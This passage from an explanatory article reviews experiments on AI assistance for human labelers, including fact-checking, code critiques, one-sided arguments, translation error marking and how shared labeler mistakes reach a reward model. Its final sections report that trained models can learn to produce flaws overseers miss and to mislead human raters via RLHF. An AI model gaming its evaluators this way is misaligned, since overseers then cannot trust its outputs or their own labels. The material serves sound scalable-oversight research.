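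The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining results with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable results, its confidence would be 61%. They kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the labelers' rating.

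This rule sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided labelers was right 71.3% of the time. With the AI labeling the rest, the combined labels were right for 89.3% of all the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The method works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests the same idea with GPT-5-mini on exam questions, long texts, fact-checking and transcripts that might show an AI deceiving someone. Combining people with the AI gained only 0.4 points. Of the 952 test questions, people were right and the AI wrong on 85, but the method sent only 9 of those to people, because the AI was too confident about the others. On the deception transcripts, its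 confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Ten groups of labelers

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided the labelers into ten groups of about 72 people, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unaided, one saw the assistant's search results, and one saw the search results and the quotations the assistant had selected. Six groups saw some combination of reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two outputs side by side, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was inaccurate. The instructions warned everyone who had help that the assistant could be wrong.

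These are the main results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| Who rated the sentences | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 60.5% |
| Unaided labelers | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Labelers with search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Labelers who also saw reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

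The paper gives two overall figures for unaided labelers, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the appendix. The second fits the rest of the data, since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and

$$0.605 \times 71.3\% + 0.395 \times 61.5\% = 67.4\%$$

The 45% in the last row is an estimate that comes from working backwards through the same sum, using the 86% and the 69.8%.

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance using the sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. Unaided labelers got 38.5% of these wrong, and labelers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got about 55% wrong, so the assistant raised the error rate by about 16 percentage points.

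*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that when GPT-5-mini suggested wrong answers, participants adopted one 61% of the time, which the paper treats as over-reliance. But the questions were very hard. Participants with the suggestions answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.3% for unaided participants, so the wrong suggestions did no measurable harm.

In the DeepMind experiment, the drop in accuracy was clearest for the two groups that saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict, one of which also saw the AI's confidence. It is harder to tell which part of the output caused the drop. Labelers who saw only the verdict and the confidence were also less accurate, but that drop was only narrowly statistically significant, and at least one display without a significant drop had an estimated drop almost as large.

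The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from the full output. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong.

Labelers who saw two opposing outputs were right 64.9% of the time, and they did no better or worse than unaided labelers on either kind of sentence. The researchers suspect that people ignored the outputs, which were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and it argued only once, while others have tested debates with several turns.

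Paying for accuracy didn't stop labelers from over-relying on the AI. Some labelers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this offer, unaided labelers were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But labelers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unaided ones. Overall, labelers also took longer with every form of help than without any.

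### How often the AI has to be right

Help that does harm when the AI is wrong can still be worthwhile if the AI is right often enough. Suppose the AI is right on a share $p$ of the items. On those items, its help raises people's accuracy by $g$ points, and on the others it lowers their accuracy by $l$ points. The average change is

$$pg - (1 - p)l$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

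If the gain when the AI is right equals the loss when it is wrong, the AI has to be right more than half the time to help overall. If the loss is three times the gain, it has to be right more than 75% of the time. This rule treats every mistake as equally harmful, but approving a false sentence may do more damage to a model's training than rejecting a true one.

Labelers who saw the reasoning and verdict gained 86 − 71.3 = 14.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 61.5 − 45 = 16.5 points when it was wrong. The AI's help therefore breaks even if the AI is right 16.5 ÷ 31.2, or 53%, of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so its help should have added about 2.4 points, which matches the table. A gain this small could easily be due to chance. Search results with quotations have no break-even point, because labelers did slightly better with them even when the AI was wrong.

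The rule can also compare two kinds of help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations gains 6.7 points when the AI is right and loses 19 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone does better than labelers who see its reasoning and verdict, so showing them the verdict is the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures. These cut-offs are rough, because labelers' gains and losses are probably different on easier sentences. Jain and colleagues tried varying the kind of help with the AI's confidence, and it did no better than using one kind throughout.

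*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that breaks the gain and the loss down further. Right advice can only help people on items they would have got wrong, and wrong advice can only hurt them on items they would have got right. If $h$ is people's accuracy without help, $a$ the chance that right advice corrects a mistake, and $b$ the chance that wrong advice spoils a correct judgement, then

$$g = (1 - h)a, \quad l = hb$$

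In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's right verdicts corrected about half of labelers' mistakes (14.7 of 28.7 points), and its wrong verdicts turned just over a quarter of their correct judgements into mistakes (16.5 of 61.5 points). As people get better at a task, they make fewer mistakes that the AI could correct and more correct judgements that it could overturn.

### Labelers with more practice

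Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of labelers, who had more practice at fact-checking. Unaided labelers now rated 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Labelers who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, rated only 70.0% correctly, significantly fewer than unaided labelers.

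By the formula, this could happen even if labelers were no easier to mislead than before. Suppose that practice raised unaided accuracy to 78% where the AI was right and 68% where it was wrong, which averages 74%. If the AI's right verdicts still led labelers to correct half of their mistakes, and its wrong verdicts still led them to abandon 27% of their correct judgements, accuracy would rise 11 points where the AI was right and fall about 18 where it was wrong. The AI would then have to be right 62% of the time to raise overall accuracy, and it was right 60.5% of the time. The actual loss of four points was larger than this calculation predicts.

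Practice also complicates the study's best result, which came from an additional run where labelers rated the 280 doubtful sentences with the help of search results and quotations. The majority view was right on 84.5% of these sentences. Combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone (a difference of about 69 sentences) and 89.3% for the AI combined with unaided labelers.

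But the 89.3% came from the first experiment, whereas labelers in the additional run could have taken part before. When the researchers compared equally practised labelers in the later experiment, the combination scored 90.3% with unaided labelers and 90.5% with labelers who had quotations. So there is good evidence that people and the AI together beat the AI alone on this task, but only weak evidence that help from the AI added much to that. A newer model would probably be right more often on these sentences, so its help would be more likely to be useful, but there would also be fewer sentences on which people could improve on its answers.

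### Convincing explanations of false claims

An earlier fact-checking experiment found a larger benefit from AI explanations, and also harm when they were wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true or false. The people who wrote the claims had used facts from Wikipedia and tried to fool others. One group of workers saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT had read the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

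| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Correct overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |

Compared with no help, the explanations raised raters' accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy if ChatGPT were right more than 35% of the time. Compared with the passages, they raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 19, so ChatGPT would have to be right about 70% of the time to break even. It was right 78% of the time, not far above that, and the explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy. The explanations saved a minute and a half per claim. Still, a company that only wanted the most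 correct answers would have done better to use ChatGPT's conclusions without human raters.

Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. They often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. In one explanation, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts, and then gave a Massachusetts town as his place of death.

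Another group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. On claims where the single explanation was wrong, these participants were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. Where the single explanation was right, they did worse, at 73% compared with 87%. One difficulty was that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. Asked to support a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he did. In the opposing explanation it correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but some participants were still misled. Unlike the opposing outputs in the DeepMind experiment, the two explanations did change people's answers, perhaps because each was only a short paragraph.

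Small errors may be especially hard to catch. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had AI help in choosing the law that applied, and their accuracy fell most when the AI's answer was wrong but almost right. Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong, so a planted error they missed did not necessarily mislead them.

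Explanations can also make wrong answers easier to catch. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants who read its explanation still reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also agreed with its right answers more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%). Overall, they were right 72.5% of the time, well above the model's 60%. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, which they can't do with claims about outside facts such as baseball records.

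### Questioning the assistant

Labelers who read a written critique usually can't ask the AI questions about it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people can. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an Anthropic model they knew to be unreliable. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the others from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

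| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The teams beat both the people and the model working alone by a wide margin. These averages don't separate out the questions the model got wrong, but the teams must have answered more than a quarter of those correctly, even if they got every question right that the model got right alone.

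Participants developed ways to test the model. They asked it for definitions and facts before mentioning the question. They also asked separately whether each possible answer was true, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. For questions about stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

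Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims on subjects they knew little about, and they became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

The conditions were also favourable. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked, although their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one in each. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The researchers reasonably wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but an unreliable assistant is most likely to harm people who already do well alone.

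### A wrong verdict with the right evidence

Jain and colleagues counted the assistant as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found the right pages and quoted them accurately before misreading them. Suppose it had quoted both figures about vitamin C correctly but concluded that strawberries are a poor source. A labeler who saw only the quotations could easily have reached the right answer, while one who saw the verdict might have followed it. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that judging each step of the assistant's output separately would measure over-reliance more accurately.

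The experiment shows that quotations did no harm when the verdict was wrong, but misleading quotations still might. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. On the rest, both ChatGPT (67.6% instead of 80.4%) and the people who relied on the passages were right less often. The DeepMind assistant's quotations were also more trustworthy than most AI output, because a program had checked that each one matched the text in the search results.

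People may also read less of the evidence if they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two documents with evidence were one click away. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. People used wrong verdicts about 36% of the time, and the explanations didn't measurably change that. No group judged the claims without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many of those mistakes the AI caused.

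When a code critic quotes a line and comments on it, the quotation is easy to check, but the comment is the critic's own reasoning. A critique is therefore more like the output that misled DeepMind's labelers than like the quotations that didn't.

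## How AI critiques change scores and preference labels

OpenAI's main results are about the critiques themselves, but it also ran four smaller tests of how critiques affect scores and preference labels. In one, labelers scored summaries, and in another, they scored answers that a different labeler had called flawless. In the other two, they chose between two summaries or two programs. Critiques lowered scores, but AI-written critiques didn't measurably help labelers choose the better answer.

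### Lower scores for summaries

Labelers in the summary experiment listed flaws in each answer and also rated it from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Without help, they rated model-written answers 5.6 on average and criticized 54% of them. With the critic's comments, the average rating was 4.9 and they criticized 78%. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the comments changed labelers' opinions of the answers, not just how many flaws they listed.

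The newly criticized answers probably don't account for the whole drop. Help raised the number of answers with at least one critique by 24 in every 100. If only those 24 had lost points, each would have lost

$$\frac{0.7}{0.24} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

which is like going from perfect to the middle of the scale. Help increased minor critiques the most, so labelers probably also gave lower scores to answers they would have criticized anyway.

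Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The drop was a correction if unaided labelers had overrated the answers. But labelers would also have given lower scores if they had accepted a few false or trivial comments about sound answers, and the critic commented even on answers with nothing wrong with them. The researchers couldn't check the accuracy of the scores for the model's answers, because only the misleading answers had planted flaws.

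If critiques lower all scores equally, they don't change the preference labels or the training that uses them. For example, a labeler who gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5 without help, and a 5 and a 4 with help, prefers A both times. To improve the labels, critiques have to lower the scores of worse answers more than those of better ones. OpenAI released the ratings of honest and misleading answers to the same questions, so other researchers can check whether help widened the gap between their scores.

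### Choosing the better of two answers

Before the main summary experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped labelers compare answers. Because there were no known right answers, they measured how well a single labeler matched the combined judgement of five unaided labelers. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced small gains that could have been chance. Labelers given critiques compared answers faster, but the researchers dropped the test because it took much more labeling to show any effect. They switched to counting critiques, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there.

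The majority vote of five unaided labelers is a poor standard for flaws that most people miss. In the main experiment, an unaided labeler found a planted flaw 27% of the time. At that rate, at least three of five labelers would notice a flaw only about 13% of the time. A labeler who noticed the flaw thanks to a critic would then usually disagree with the majority and count as wrong. This may have hidden some of the benefit of the model's critiques, though critiques written by people did show a benefit under the same standard.

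The researchers also used critiques to choose the best of several answers to a question. The model wrote the answers and critiqued each one, people rated how serious the reported flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the least serious flaws. They then checked the choice against people's rankings of the answers. The results were noisy, but choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two, and choosing from eight possibly worked worse than choosing from four. One likely reason is that a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer whose flaws the model can't explain.

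Programming problems provide a better standard, because tests can show whether a program works. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult, competition-style problems many times each, until they had programs that passed the tests and programs that failed. Labelers from the same pool as in the main code experiment saw one of each and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. They did slightly better with an AI critique of both programs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

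The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power. Problems that were hard enough to challenge labelers were also hard for ChatGPT, which needed many attempts to write a program that passed. The critic had one attempt at each critique, and it couldn't find the bugs. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts probably doesn't understand it well enough to explain in one attempt why a particular program fails. The researchers used an early critic without the search method that later improved CriticGPT, and they didn't test a critic with much more computing power.

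The ban on running code probably also made the critiques less useful. A claim that a program fails on an empty list takes seconds to test by running the program but can take minutes to check by hand. Labelers saw a critique of each program, so they may have had to decide which of the two critiques was true.

Preference labels can be unreliable even without critiques. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then showed them the answer they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected instead. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One had preferred an answer that connected the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

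Participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also showed only one answer, so they couldn't compare the two. Still, a labeler who can fluently defend an answer they rejected could probably also defend a label they adopted because of an AI critique. Written reasons, which OpenAI also collected from its graders, are therefore weak evidence that a judgement was the labeler's own.

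### Answers that a labeler had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. If the critique reported a problem, a labeler reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the labeler said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second labeler rated a "flawless" answer similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

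The two percentages don't describe the same answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, whereas the 6% isn't limited to those. If the critic reports a problem in a share $f$ of the answers, and labelers review only those, they mark down

$$0.24 \times f$$

of all the answers. If the critic objects to half of them, that is 12%, or twice the unaided rate. If it objects to a quarter, it is 6%, the same as without critiques. The paper doesn't say how often the critic objected. Even at a quarter the critic would be useful, because labelers would find as many problems by rereading 25 answers as they would by rereading 100.

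The gap between 24% and 6% could have three causes. The critic may have picked out worse answers, which a second labeler would have marked down more often even without a critique. The critique may have helped labelers notice real problems. Or it may have persuaded them that good answers were bad. To separate these causes, the researchers needed unaided labelers to review the same answers the critic had objected to.

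There were no known right answers to show which labeler was correct when one called an answer flawless and another, who had read a critique of it, called it seriously flawed. The paper's abstract says that critics "successfully identify hundreds of errors" in such data, but that count depends on the judgement of labelers who had already read the critique. These labelers did not simply defer to the critic, though, because in 76% of reviews they didn't think it had found a serious problem. The critiques that the reward model scored highest were more likely to report problems that labelers judged to be real, and less likely to report hallucinated ones.

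### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one-sided arguments, such as a critic's case against an answer, change people's ratings. The study used 100 everyday questions from two collections, and each question had an accepted right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Five people then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments.

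One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o objected that many people share a bedroom. This objection adds no information about the person in the question and only describes a circumstance in which the answer would be worse.

These are the averages over the two collections:

| What raters read | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
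|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| An argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| An argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point and those of wrong answers by about half a point, partly because wrong answers had less room to fall. Whatever the cause, a labeler who reads a criticism of both answers will still tend to prefer the right one, but by a smaller margin, so they will choose the wrong one more often. A critic could therefore lower scores across the board, as in the summary experiment, while making them less useful for distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

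Even arguments for right answers also lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for something obvious. Another possible reason is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, whose participants may have rated differently. That problem doesn't affect comparisons between the arguments. Right answers averaged 3.88 with an argument in favour and 3.00 with an argument against, although the questions required only common sense.

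### Suggested labels with planted mistakes

Some labeling tasks go further than a critique and suggest the label itself. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted mistakes in some, and they had expert labels to compare the answers with.

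Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers counted only the last seven, four of which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the mistakes where the AI had supposedly misread a number, about 77% where it had taken a figure from the wrong row or year, and 31% where it had broken one of the task's rules about which figures count. They also rejected right answers when they didn't know a rule well enough. In one table, 79% of participants misjudged a correct figure that only someone who understood two ways of accounting for purchased electricity could verify.

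The 31% looks like over-reliance, but the experiment can't confirm that because nobody worked without the suggested figures. People who misunderstood a rule might have chosen the same wrong figure on their own.

A week before the task, some participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the mistakes but also rejected more of the correct figures, and they were more accurate overall. People who hadn't answered the questions behaved much like those who were favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted accuracy better than demographic characteristics did.

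The sceptics' advantage depends partly on how many mistakes the researchers planted. Someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have been right 57% of the time. If scepticism helped people catch 10 more of every 100 mistakes but made them reject 5 more of every 100 correct figures, accuracy in this test would rise by about 3.6 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 3.5 points, so hiring sceptical labelers would make the labels worse.

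The researchers also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures and so missed more mistakes, which the paper describes as a cognitive shortcut. But they rejected fewer correct figures too, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference disappeared when the researchers took participants' characteristics into account. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, nor did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect.

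On subjective tasks, suggestions can change labels without any sign that labelers have misunderstood the task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, suggested labels moved workers' choices toward the model's, but workers with suggestions failed basic comprehension questions about as often as workers without them. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the form labeled them as AI-generated.

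### Marking translation errors in advance

Translation is one of the few fields where researchers have tested the whole process, from AI comments to a person's final score. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German translations and then score each segment, usually a sentence or so, from 0 to 100. Some started from clean text and others from text in which a GPT-4 program had already marked possible errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks, much like labelers with a pre-filled critique.

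| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

Time per error fell by 40 seconds, but time per segment fell by only about 10%. The AI alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the marks were already there and translators weren't finding errors twice as fast. (The 71 seconds per error must come from a different way of averaging, since dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives 129.) As with the summaries, scores fell, and the researchers think the marks drew attention to what was wrong with the translations.

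Zouhar and colleagues report that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking, was low. One reason they give is that translators edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not become less careful over time. The translators could still have been too trusting from the start.

The researchers also garbled some translations, for example by changing the end of a sentence to "the meeting squirrels are never", and left the garbled part unmarked. Translators with AI marks noticed and marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But on the measure closest to a training label, whether they scored the garbled version lower than the original, they did so only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. The paper's overall pass rates, 69% with AI marks and 65% without, average these results with a count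 of the errors marked.

These checks also can't detect false marks that translators accept, because a translator who kept every false mark but noticed the squirrels would pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested how often translators accept false marks. They marked random one- or two-word pieces of translations as major errors and mixed these false marks with another translator's marks. Professional translators then reviewed the marks without knowing where they came from. They left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones, though the researchers had expected almost none. A random mark should be easier to reject than a plausible mistake by an AI, so the rate for real AI errors could be higher.

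In the same study, translators who started from real AI marks added roughly two errors for every one the AI had marked. Translators who worked from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did. Yet one of those systems used the same GPT-4 method as the 2024 study, where the AI marked over three times as many errors as people. The translators in the later study may have searched more thoroughly because they regularly did this kind of detailed marking.

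Starting from AI marks also seems to have made the translators more accurate. Riley and colleagues compared their marks with those of other translators, who had rechecked human work without seeing the AI's marks. Translators who started from AI marks agreed more closely with these marks than those who started from scratch, apart from one tie, and they took 2% to 12% less time. This comparison is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between people who all saw the same AI marks. In the 2024 study, scores from translators with AI marks also matched earlier expert evaluations at least as well as scores from those without.

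### Why the studies disagree about bias

The studies recorded different things and had different ways of deciding what was right:

| Study | What people recorded | Standard for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, main experiment | Critiques and scores | Planted flaws for critiques, none for scores |
| Saunders and colleagues, comparisons | Preference labels | Five unaided labelers |
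| McAleese and colleagues, teams | Critiques only | Known bugs and graders |
| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | Scores | None |
| McAleese and colleagues, competition code | Preference labels | Tests run on the programs |
| Wu | Preference labels, without critiques | The person's own earlier choice |
| Palta and colleagues | Scores | The accepted answer |
| Beck and colleagues | Acceptance of a suggested figure | Expert labels |
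| Zouhar and colleagues | Error marks and scores | Garbled text and earlier expert evaluations |
| Riley and colleagues | Error marks | Planted false marks and other translators |

"Bias" therefore means something different in each study. Palta and colleagues count any change in the average rating after people read an argument, even if nobody's choice between the answers would change. Beck and colleagues count accepting a wrong figure, even though people might also have chosen it without the AI. Zouhar and colleagues looked for errors that translators missed because the AI hadn't marked them, while Riley and colleagues counted false marks that translators kept. A translator could do well on one of these two tests and badly on the other.

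How hard an error is to spot matters as much as the definition. Most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed a broken accounting rule, which is harder to notice than a sentence about squirrels in the middle of a business text. The lower bias among translators may also partly reflect their skill, since they were professionals, while the people who rated emissions figures and everyday questions were crowd workers.

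Averages also hide large differences between people doing the same job. In the English-to-German test, the median translator kept 13.5% of the false marks, but one kept 78.8%. Many labeling projects collect only one preference label per pair of answers, so no one else would judge the pairs given to a labeler like that.

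## How labelers' shared mistakes reach the trained model

A company can guard against one careless labeler by collecting several labels for each answer and taking the majority. This works when labelers make different mistakes. But if they all read the same false critique, many may make the same mistake, and collecting more labels can then make the result worse.

### Independent and shared mistakes

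Here is a made-up example. Five labelers judge the same answer, and each has a 25% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one labeler's mistake makes another's no more likely, the majority is wrong only when three, four or five of them happen to be wrong together:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.25)^3(0.75)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.25)^4(0.75) + (0.25)^5 = 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 \approx 10\%$$

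Now suppose all five see the same false critique, and each accepts it with a probability of 60%. The same sum gives

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 68\%$$

More labelers help in the first case and do harm in the second:

| Chance of a wrong result (made-up example) | 1 labeler | 5 labelers | 25 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, 25% each | 25% | 10% | 0.3% |
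| Same false critique, each accepts it 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 85% |

If labelers err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single labeler only when each accepts the false critique less than 50% of the time. At 40%, a majority of five would be wrong 32% of the time, three times as often as five labelers without the critique.

Real acceptance rates fall on both sides of 50%, the point above which a majority vote adds errors instead of removing them. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, labelers who saw the AI's mistaken reasoning and verdict were wrong about 55% of the time, compared with 38.5% for unaided labelers. If every sentence were equally hard, a majority of five would be wrong 59% of the time with the AI's help and 29% without it. But the professional translators who reviewed planted false marks kept at most a quarter of them, and a vote would have removed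 most of those.

The 68% also applies only to answers with a false critique. Suppose the critic gives a false critique on 10% of answers, and on the other 90% its help cuts each labeler's error rate from 25% to 10%. A majority of five labelers would then be wrong on 7.6% of all answers, compared with 10.4% without the critic. The critic reduces the total number of mistakes, but its false critiques cause about nine out of ten of the remaining ones. With these numbers, the total would be higher than without the critic only if more than about 14% of answers had a false critique.

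Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared mistakes do to a vote among AI models. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly on whether one follows from the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' mistakes, written $\bar{\phi}$, was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ voters are worth:

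$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

At a correlation of 0.39, any number of models would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar test in which ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

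By the same formula, the five labelers in the made-up example who share a critic are worth about three independent labelers. Giving each of them a critique from a different developer's model might help less than it seems, because Kohli found that models from different developers shared mistakes almost as often as models from the same developer.

AI suggestions can also push many labelers toward the same answers, and a majority vote doesn't necessarily remove that influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a majority of five unaided workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. These labels were matters of interpretation, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake.

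### What the reward model learns

Many projects collect only one label per pair of answers, so there is no majority vote. Instead, the reward model averages labelers' judgments by learning from many labels on similar answers.

CriticGPT's false comment about encryption, which recommended the package name `Cryptodome` instead of the correct `Crypto`, shows how a shared mistake could get through. Suppose many pairs of answers differ only in this name, and labelers who have read the comment choose the wrong name 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will fit these labels by scoring the wrong name higher by

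$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.4$$

If labelers instead made independent mistakes and chose the right name 75% of the time, the reward model would score the right name higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Random mistakes shrink the gap between a good answer and a bad one but leave the good one ahead. The shared mistake puts the wrong name ahead by 0.4, and ten thousand more labels of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Training on these scores would push the main model toward the wrong name.

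If neither the critic nor the labeler notices a flaw, answers that contain it lose no points, and they may gain some if the flaw makes them shorter or tidier. Labelers may search less where the critic made no comment, as code reviewers seem to. The main model can learn to produce such flaws without any information about the critic, because it tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for their scores.

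### Models that learned to look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained on flawed human judgement can become more convincing without becoming much more correct, though the study did not include an AI critic.

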